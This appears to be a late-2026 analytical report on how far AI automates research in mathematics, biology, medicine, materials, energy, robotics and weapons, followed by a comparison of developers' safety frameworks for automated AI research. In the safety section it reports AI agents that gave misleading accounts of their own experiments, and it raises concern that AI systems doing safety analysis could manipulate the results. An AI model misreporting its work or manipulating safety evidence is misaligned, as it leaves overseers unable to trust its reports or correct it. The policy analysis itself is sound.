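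OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October, with a proof in Lean. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The "o(n)" means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, so AI had overturned a common assumption in the field.

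In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can help with unstructured data. On most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The proof passed verification in Lean, and human experts have worked through it and understood it.

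On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI solved an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem by proving that VP and VNP are different. The determinant and the permanent are similar formulas for turning a grid of numbers into a single number. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs came with Lean code, and their methods look similar to those in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

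The same day, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model anyone can use, had generated all the main ideas. They checked the work themselves, then simplified and clarified it.

Google DeepMind's agents had more human help when they proved a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture in December. In ordinary arithmetic every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails. Class groups measure how badly it fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

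### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, roughly as if each number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. This rule predicts about 78,630 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 in this example.

As of August, neither people nor AI had made any progress on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. OpenAI's October release contained two proofs of a weaker version. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is stronger than the original.

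Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts to get closer to the result, although he felt he could not keep up with Claude near the end. Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the code has 17 million lines, probably more than people have ever written in Lean.

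Nobody could check that by reading it. Instead, Lean's users confirmed four things within a day, which Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

1. Lean's mathematics library already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
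4. Several separate programs accepted the proof, including two with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before anybody understood why. This method requires a statement that people already trust. If an AI proposed a new theory with its own definitions, people would first have to check whether the definitions meant what they seemed to mean.

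### Whether this ability carries over

The autumn's proofs are strong evidence against the sceptics' view that coming up with new ideas would be among the hardest parts of research to automate, because reworking known methods had failed on these problems for decades.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He adds that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. Progress has also been fast. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model, which began training on 28 August, had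 solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September.

Trying thousands of ideas and keeping the winners works well in mathematics because proof checkers almost never accept a wrong proof. Elsewhere it can mostly select for luck, as it did when Owen and Bye's agents reran nearly identical training runs. Suppose an AI company tries 4,000 ideas for training methods, of which 1% work. If all of those pass its experiments, but so do 5% of the rest, it gets 40 good methods and 198 bad ones, so more than four in five of its discoveries are false. With a test as reliable as a proof checker, it would get the 40 and almost nothing else.

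Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for the parts of AI research where results can be scored reliably. Mathematics also needs no experiments, so a model can try again as soon as an attempt fails.

AI also drew on a great deal of human work. The Riemann proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said, according to Quanta Magazine. An AI that can combine so much knowledge should be useful in any field with a large literature. It would have less to build on where the important knowledge is unpublished or undiscovered.

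People also chose most of the problems. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström describes a fellow researcher who argued that AI isn't really creative because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. His reply is fair on creativity, since hardly any human mathematician has posed such a question either. But a laboratory can run without people only if AI chooses its questions, and proofs of well-known conjectures don't test whether AI can do that.

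AI's poor results at inventing training methods suggest that its mathematical ability hasn't fully carried over to this work. However, most of the proofs came from stronger, unreleased models. Companies could clear this up by giving those models a test like Owen and Bye's, based on a training method the models haven't seen.

### What is left for mathematicians

Many mathematicians argue that their real goal was always human understanding, and that a proof was only a sign of it. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, wants universities to reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded new proofs (Sanderson, 2026, *If math is more than proof*). The mathematician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the community's reaction to AI generally positive, even though everyone expects their daily work to change.

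Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, is more worried. In early September, Tao (2026) warned that AI could solve the Navier-Stokes problem in a way that spoiled it as a source of new ideas. The problem asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer matters less in practice than what people might learn by looking for it. OpenAI announced a solution five days after Tao's warning. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a later study found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be correct, but someone who studies the written argument may not learn why.

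Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to work out the ideas in the Riemann proof, because they move "only at biological speeds". Explaining such proofs could keep them busy for a long time, unless AI learns to explain them too. Alpöge expects huge simplifications, probably very soon.

AI may also take over the checking of proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. One expert had been reading the draft for months, Torres reports, but within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

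In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people often say it has solved chess. Chess players carried on after computers beat them because they enjoy the game, and mathematicians who want to understand things have a similar reason to continue. But a company that needs a better algorithm may not care whether anyone understands it. Moshkovitz sees a possible future that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas", with AI helping to check them and work them out. People would then still decide what is worth proving, the part of mathematical research that AI has done least so far.

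## Biology, energy, robotics and weapons

Researchers in biology, energy, robotics and weapons development can rarely check a result as quickly as a computer can check a proof that an AI system writes in Lean, which usually takes hours at most. They have to grow the cells, build the device or treat the patients and see what happens. AI has sped up some of the work before these tests, but there is little sign yet that it has shortened the slowest tests.

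Anthropic uses AI research, which is easier to assess, as a proxy for automation in these fields instead of measuring that automation directly. Its reasons haven't changed since February 2026.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Biologists have long automated whole experiments. In 2009 Adam, a robot built by Ross King's team, became the first machine to make a scientific discovery by itself when it worked out what several yeast genes do, according to Губайловский in *«ИИ-исследователь» самостоятельно выдвигает гипотезы и ставит биологические эксперименты с помощью роботов*.

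A later robot, Eve, now works with language models at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. It runs in a closed loop, using the results of each experiment to help choose the next. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that can identify biological questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the results with minimal human intervention. Губайловский reports that the system analysed 60,000 parameters of baker's yeast and generated about 2,000 hypotheses about how nutrients affect the cells' growth and stress resistance. It then turned its hypotheses into instructions for the robots, scored its predictions and updated its knowledge for the next round.

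The Chalmers system covers every stage of a project, which few AI systems do outside mathematics and computing. But it works on yeast, which is about the easiest organism to experiment on automatically. Yeast grows overnight and costs almost nothing, and machines can measure its growth. Adam automated a similar cycle of experiments 17 years earlier, yet people still do most of the work in biology. The narrow range of experiments that robots can do has partly held automation back, and better language models don't widen that range.

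AI companies have begun to announce biological discoveries too. On 23 September Anthropic said that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. Some people object to calling AI the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. For forecasting automation, who gets credit matters less than how much of the work people did. If people chose the question and collected the data, and the system found a pattern in it, the system would still need people for the next discovery.

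OpenScientist is an open-source AI system that takes a question from a scientist, reads the literature, forms hypotheses and analyses existing data. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had experts evaluate it on five case studies. In one, it used blood proteins to build a model that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data it had not used. In another, it proposed a mechanism linking tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, to changes in the acidity of the cell's recycling compartments. The analyses took minutes, and Roberts and colleagues say people would need months. If they are right, data analysis could soon take up very little of a biologist's time, though confirming a proposed mechanism still takes laboratory work.

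According to the biomedical researcher Marinka Zitnik, programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have done well in mathematics because each check costs almost nothing, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed several findings produced by AI systems, but Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

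The number of rounds possible in a year makes a large difference. At three hours an attempt, OpenAI's mathematics model could make nearly 3,000 attempts a year, each building on the last. If a cell experiment takes a week, a laboratory gets 52 rounds. It can run many experiments at once in each round, which helps when there are many separate ideas to test, but helps much less when the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

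A September report from MIT and Google similarly found that AI had made hypotheses easy to generate and that experiments were becoming the bottleneck, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026).

### Scores that are already old

Benchmarks from 2025 showed AI doing badly at complete scientific tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives these results:

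| Test | Best AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBench: more than 2,700 chemistry questions | Above the human average | Expert chemists |
| PaperArena: research questions that require several tools and papers | 38.8% | 83.5% for people with PhDs |
| BixBench: analysing real biological data | About 17% | None given |
| ReplicationBench: reproducing whole astrophysics papers | Under 20% | The published results |

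These scores are a poor guide to the end of 2026. The BixBench result comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. The same report called major open problems in mathematics "well beyond current capabilities" months before AI solved some of the most famous ones. In 2026, agents still fell well short of published papers on the newer ResearchClawBench. None of these tests requires a physical experiment, so they leave the slowest part of the work untested.

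Weather forecasting is an encouraging exception. In 2025, Aardvark Weather became the first single AI system to run the entire forecasting process, from raw observations to the forecast. Meteorologists have decades of records to train on and can check every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. So AI can take over a whole workflow in a physical science when data are plentiful and predictions can be checked quickly. Stanford HAI notes that climate modelling lags behind because projections cover decades and the future climate will differ from anything in the records. Biology has plenty of DNA sequences, but far less data on what happens when researchers alter a cell.

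### AI-designed drugs in trials

Medicine has the best data on how AI's ideas perform in physical tests. Regulators expect three phases of human trials for a new drug. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

The most widely cited analysis, by Jayatunga and co-authors, covers 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds that had finished Phase 1 succeeded, or 88%. Of the 10 that had finished Phase 2, 4 succeeded, or 40%, which is about the usual rate.

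*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and AI isn't yet better than people at answering that question.

Even the success in Phase 1 may owe less to AI than it seems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and co-authors, who point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The size of AI's advantage also depends on which historical success rate is used. Reviews usually give 40–65% for Phase 1, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says about 70% of drugs move on to the next phase, which would make the advantage much smaller.

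The samples are also tiny. With 4 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true Phase 2 success rate runs from about 17% to 69%. That range is consistent with AI having made drugs much more likely to work, or less likely.

A newer comparison avoids some of these problems by matching AI programmes with others at companies of the same kind and size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI programmes at small companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period, substantially more than their peers. In Phase 2, they did about as well as their peers. This is mildly encouraging, because if AI had only been helping weak drugs pass Phase 1, more of them should have failed in Phase 2.

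By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists the candidates that have got furthest:

| Drug and disease | AI's part | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations assessed more than 13,000 compounds | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, for scarring of the lungs | AI chose both the target and the molecule | Phase 3 began in September 2026, with results due in October 2029 |
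| GB-0895, for severe asthma | AI improved an antibody | Two Phase 3 trials, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029 |

The psoriasis drug zasocitinib looks very effective. In its two main trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. It also cleared skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for an existing drug of the same type, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But scientists already knew the drug's target, and the research president of Nimbus, which found the compound in 2020, doesn't want to call it the first approved AI drug.

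Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose what to try because, according to a lead investigator, nobody had previously linked its target to this kind of scarring. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres after 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The Phase 3 trial, which will treat about 320 patients for a year, should show whether the improvement lasts.

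Some efforts to develop drugs with AI have failed or been delayed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics identified using AI, got no further than an early trial. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind's work on protein structures, raised $2.1 billion in May but had not treated a patient by the middle of 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Its target for starting trials had slipped from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Strong software and plenty of money don't guarantee a quick start, but conventional drug companies have failures and delays too, so these cases don't show that AI drugs are worse.

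### What faster discovery does to a drug programme

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with four for early discovery and six for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the four years become 0.4 and the whole programme takes 6.4 years, which is only about 1.6 times as fast.

| What changes | Length of the programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | None |
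| Discovery goes 10 times as fast | 6.4 years | 1.6 times |
| Discovery is instant | 6 years | 1.7 times |
| Trials and approval take half as long | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| Discovery goes 10 times as fast, and trials and approval take half as long | 3.4 years | 2.9 times |

Real programmes have gained less. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts rentosertib's discovery at about 18 months, against the typical four to five years. The drug entered Phase 1 in 2021, so if its Phase 3 results arrive in October 2029, the trials will have taken about eight years. The whole process will then have taken nine or ten years instead of the 12 or 13 it would have taken with ordinary discovery, making it about 1.3 times as fast. Instant discovery would save only another 18 months.

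Zasocitinib gives some support to Amodei's expectation that better drugs will get through trials faster. Its effect is large and visible within weeks, and it may reach the market seven years after Nimbus identified the compound, whereas the clinical phase alone takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. But seven years for such a clear success is still far from the one year Amodei hopes for. Across the industry, development has slowed. In 2025 it took as long as at any point in the past decade, Roland reports, because trials lasted longer, partly owing to slow enrolment, and companies waited longer between trials.

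Progress in medicine can also accelerate without any single programme getting faster. Companies could test ten times as many drugs at once, but they would need far more patients, doctors and money. They could also fail less often. About 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase 1 are eventually approved, so each approval takes about 13 candidates. If half of those pass Phase 1, about six go on to Phase 2. Raising the Phase 1 success rate to 88% would cut the number of candidates needed from 13 to about seven, but about six would still have to go through Phase 2 if later success rates stayed the same. So far, AI has therefore mostly reduced the number of Phase 1 trials needed per approval, and these are the cheapest trials.

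Doubling the Phase 2 success rate from 40% to 80% would help much more, because each approval would then need only about three Phase 2 trials. This requires a better understanding of disease, which is where AI that reasons well about biology could make the largest difference. ProMarket similarly argues that clinical trials and the failures within them account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new drug, and that AI has made almost no difference there so far.

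### Materials that weren't new

Materials science seems better suited to automation than medicine, because new materials don't have to be tested in patients and a laboratory can often make a small sample within days. It has also provided the clearest reason to be cautious about announced discoveries.

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had predicted 380,000 stable crystals. At the same time, the team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that its robots had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. In 2024 the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined A-Lab's data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In many cases, the software had predicted an orderly crystal, with each metal in its own position, while the robots had probably made a known compound in which the metals were mixed at random. The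 laboratory's automated analysis couldn't tell the difference. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Microsoft's MatterGen designs materials with requested properties, and Stanford HAI credits it with producing more than twice as many new and stable candidates as earlier methods. When a laboratory made one of its designs, the sample's resistance to compression was within 20% of the target. But in 2025 the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that researchers had described the compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

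In both cases, the robots or chemists made something close to the design. The mistakes were in identifying what they had made and judging whether it was new. Current language models read the literature far better than 2023 systems did, so they should catch more known compounds. Interpreting an ambiguous X-ray pattern is harder, because a plausible wrong answer can fit the data nearly as well as the right one.

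### Batteries, fusion and the power grid

In a battery project from 2024, Microsoft's software narrowed 32 million candidate materials to 18 in about 80 hours. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory then made one of them and used it in a working prototype. The material could replace up to 70% of the lithium in the part of the battery where it is used. The prototype took months, however, and a manufacturer would still have to show that such a battery lasts for years and is cheap to produce. However quickly AI can choose a material, testing whether it survives ten years of use can only partly be sped up, for example by charging and discharging the battery faster than a customer would.

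AI's best-known success in fusion is in controlling reactors called tokamaks, which hold a hot gas in place with magnetic coils that have to be adjusted thousands of times a second. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in simulation and used it to hold the gas in several shapes in a real tokamak. This can save engineers a lot of work when they design an experiment. It doesn't solve the problem of finding materials that can survive inside a power plant for years, and engineers would still have to build the plant.

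The US government has the largest public programme in this area, the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. It grew to nearly 300 research projects in its first year, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*. Dario Gil, the under secretary in charge, said that AI could simulate the power grid 1,000 times faster. This would save about a week for a planner who spends one week of a two-year project on simulations. It would help much more if planners used the extra speed to compare thousands of designs, but they would still have to get permits and build the lines.

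The programme's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That means growth of about 7% a year, which would be extraordinary for a whole country's research. It is still much slower than the doubling that Anthropic thinks it has already seen or will soon see in AI. The government could be too cautious, or it could be allowing for research that has to wait for equipment and construction.

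### Robots as a subject and as laboratory staff

Robotics is itself a key domain, and better robots could also do the physical work that slows research in the other fields.

Robotics has a lot in common with AI research. Engineers can train a robot's software in simulation and test it on a real machine the same afternoon. But they lack training data, because language models learned from text that people had already written, while nobody has recorded the forces and movements in billions of hours of manual work.

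One way around this is to take a model that has learned from images and text on the web and train it on a smaller number of robot demonstrations. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for the previous model. That result is more than three years old, and if Erdil is right, robots will be able to fold laundry well next year.

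A robot needs to be much more reliable in a laboratory than in a laundry. If an experiment has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. A dropped sock is easy to notice, but a small error in measuring out a liquid may not show up until it produces a misleading result weeks later.

Specialised laboratories avoid much of this problem by using standard trays and fixed machines, so the robots always find things in the same place. Running them doesn't require the best AI either. Stanford HAI mentions ChemAgents, a robotic chemist that made and improved materials under the control of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 that is far weaker than today's. But each laboratory can do only the experiments its designers planned for. A general-purpose robot could use the equipment in any ordinary laboratory, so AI systems that choose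 their own experiments could work on far more of biology and chemistry.

Robots would make experiments cheaper and more numerous, but they would speed up only some of them. If cells need three days to grow, even a perfect robot working day and night would have to wait three days.

Building large numbers of robots would also require factories, motors and batteries. Robot makers have to build each machine, so they can't expand as quickly as AI companies, which can copy software in seconds. If robots became good enough to build other robots, production would speed up, but much more slowly than progress in a software feedback loop.

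### Weapons research

Public evidence is thinnest on weapons, the field where secret progress would be most dangerous. Governments keep both their best results and their failures secret, but they have reasons to publicise some successes, such as deterring rivals or winning funding. Published cases could therefore make AI look more or less useful than it is.

Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one now comes close to a test of automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic defined it by how much AI would help a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The July version is based instead on whether AI could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred leading ones in the world. This is narrower than automating a whole field, but both concern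 whether a team can do without scarce human experts. Anthropic sets no comparable test for missiles, drones or other conventional weapons.

In April 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, said that AI had flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot. In less than a year, the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, but it had only 21 test flights to find out whether the changes worked in the air. At the launch of the Genesis Mission in November 2025, the Department of Energy said it would use AI to help keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable and to develop defence materials faster.

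How quickly AI research could improve weapons depends on the weapon. Better targeting software for an existing drone could be installed on thousands of drones in a day, but a new fighter aircraft needs factories, test flights and trained crews. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Even if AI had halved the design work, the aircraft would still have taken many years. A country that automated weapons research would therefore gain an advantage first in software and in cheap devices that it could already mass-produce.

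### Whether AI research is a fair proxy

Anthropic's proxy is a reasonable early warning. The same general models that write code and prove theorems also analyse biological data and plan experiments, so a jump in AI research ability should soon bring better ideas in other fields. AI research also has fewer physical delays than any of those fields, so it is likely to be the first key domain AI can automate.

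Clinical trial results for AI-designed drugs are a poor guide to how fast AI is advancing in other fields. Since 2015 AI has gone from barely being able to write a coherent paragraph to solving very difficult problems in mathematics, while the Phase 2 success rate of AI-designed drugs has stayed close to the usual 40%. Most of those drugs date from before the current models, so the next generation may do better, but nobody will know for several years.

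Measurements of AI research, used as a proxy, could also miss some scientific advances, because many come from small specialised models rather than the large general ones that AI companies build. Stanford HAI describes a genetics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that outperformed one with 40 billion, and finds that most AI models for science come from universities and governments. A specialised system could therefore transform one branch of weapons or energy research while AI companies' own researchers were still indispensable.

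A direct measurement need not be very expensive. An automated laboratory could split its capacity equally between experiments chosen by AI and experiments chosen by human scientists, without telling the people who judge the results who chose each experiment. If AI's choices led to more confirmed findings for the same number of experiments, it would have passed human researchers in one part of one physical science. Repeating the test with each new model would show how closely progress there follows progress in AI research.

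### Which fields are closest

Any ranking of these fields is partly a judgement, but the most important factors are how quickly tests produce results, how clear those results are, and how much of the physical work machines can already do.

| Rank | Field | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI research | Most experiments run on computers, and AI already does much of the work |
| 2 | Software for robots | Tests take minutes or hours, but training data are scarce |
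| 3 | Laboratory biology and early drug discovery | AI can run some complete projects, but only with simple organisms and standard equipment |
| 4 | New materials | Robots can make samples in days, but have misidentified what they made |
| 5 | Medicine, from discovery to approval | Human trials take years, and AI has not clearly improved the chance that a drug works |
| 6 | Energy, from discovery to working power plants | Durability tests, permits and construction take years or decades |

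The third and fourth places in the ranking could easily change, since better tools for identifying crystals might let a laboratory automate materials research before most of biology is automated. Weapons software probably belongs near the top and large new weapons systems near the bottom. Secret programmes may be well ahead of anything public.

In their survey *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do large-scale exploration and run experiments while people continue to frame problems, judge results and take responsibility. This describes most laboratories today reasonably well, but it is weaker as a forecast. People remain responsible for drug trials because the law requires it, and that requirement could last for decades. They choose the questions because they are still better at it, but results in mathematics suggest that such an advantage can disappear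 within a year or two.

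## What developers' safety policies require when research is automated

AI research will probably be the first key domain that AI can automate, so AI companies will have to decide how to handle it before anyone else does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities and the protections each ability requires. All three frameworks cover automated AI research as well as more familiar dangers, such as help with biological weapons. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, some of its planned protections were not due until January or later.

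### Why automated research has its own threshold

In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic guessed that automated research was the threat most likely to transform the world. It wrote that the value at stake could be a multiple of that for any other threat in the report, though its staff had not agreed on how likely such an outcome was.

One reason is that faster AI research would bring every other danger sooner. Suppose a company needs nine months to build protections against an ability it expects in a year. If the pace of progress doubles, the ability arrives in six months and the protections are three months late, even though the ability is no more dangerous than before.

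Automation would also make a model far more valuable to steal. An ordinary stolen model is soon out of date, but one that can do the work of a research staff can build the next model for the thief, and can probably train away the safeguards too. Anthropic worries that an authoritarian government could gain a self-reinforcing lead in AI and use it to gain a lead in weapons and surveillance.

The danger could also come from inside a company. The head of an AI company now depends on hundreds of researchers, who can refuse a task, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI did their work, a few people with privileged access could start a dangerous project without anyone else knowing.

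Finally, AI systems would produce much of the evidence about their own safety. They already contribute to it. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. This does little harm while people do the main analysis. But the agents that Owen and Bye tested gave misleading accounts of their own experiments. A company that relied on such agents for its safety research might not find out that its models were dangerous.

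### How three companies define the level

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, according to Anthropic. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two for machine-learning research. Either company may have changed its wording since.

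Several of the protections refer to a scale from the research institute RAND that rates how well a company secures its models against theft. The scale runs from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

| Framework and level | What reaches the level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D in key domains | AI could replace all the research staff, or progress doubles largely because of automation | Anthropic's own planned protections, and outside review of some risk reports |
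| OpenAI: High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI: Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Security at about SL3, and a documented safety case |
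| Google DeepMind: automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security at about SL4, and a documented safety case |

The same laboratory could exceed one company's threshold and fall far below another's. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI. Such a doubling would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's lower one, but it would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level concerns how much AI helps researchers, so a company could reach it before its models began to improve any faster.

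OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest stated consequence, a halt, but the halt might come late. The definition requires progress at five times the old pace for several months, and at that pace a company makes what used to be a year's progress in about ten weeks. OpenAI's policy also lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach, but reaching it doesn't oblige the company to stop.

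### What Anthropic will do alone and what it wants from everyone

Anthropic divides its response in its current policy between its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Experimental security projects, and better testing of its safeguards | A strong argument that even the most capable states couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe |
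| Insiders | Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour | Controls on everyone, up to and including the chief executive |
| Misaligned models | Systematic tests of how Claude behaves, including study of its internal workings | A strong argument that models have no dangerous goals or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
| Mistakes in the company's own judgement | Risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews | Independent bodies that decide whether a developer's arguments are good enough |

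Anthropic's plan for itself is a list of projects it promises to carry out, while its plan for the industry describes results it wants achieved. A company could finish every security project on its list and still be unable to keep out a determined state. Anthropic accepts this and writes that it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI by itself.

The industry recommendation for this threshold is security at roughly SL4. RAND considers SL5, the highest level, "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

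The recommendation about chief executives is unusual for a company document. Anthropic wants controls strong enough that even someone with the highest level of access couldn't get significant help to cause a catastrophe, including from internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products. Missing safeguards on such tools can easily go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons were not running on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

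In its recommendation about misaligned models, Anthropic also wants developers to examine whether AI systems that do much of the safety analysis have manipulated the results. It doesn't specify how to do this, which is hard because a company might have to use other AI systems to search for the manipulation.

### Who checks Anthropic's judgement

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which presents its argument about how dangerous its models are and why it continues to develop them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough.

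If the company relies heavily on the claim that its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version was misleading.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion for themselves. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version and have 30 days to comment. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

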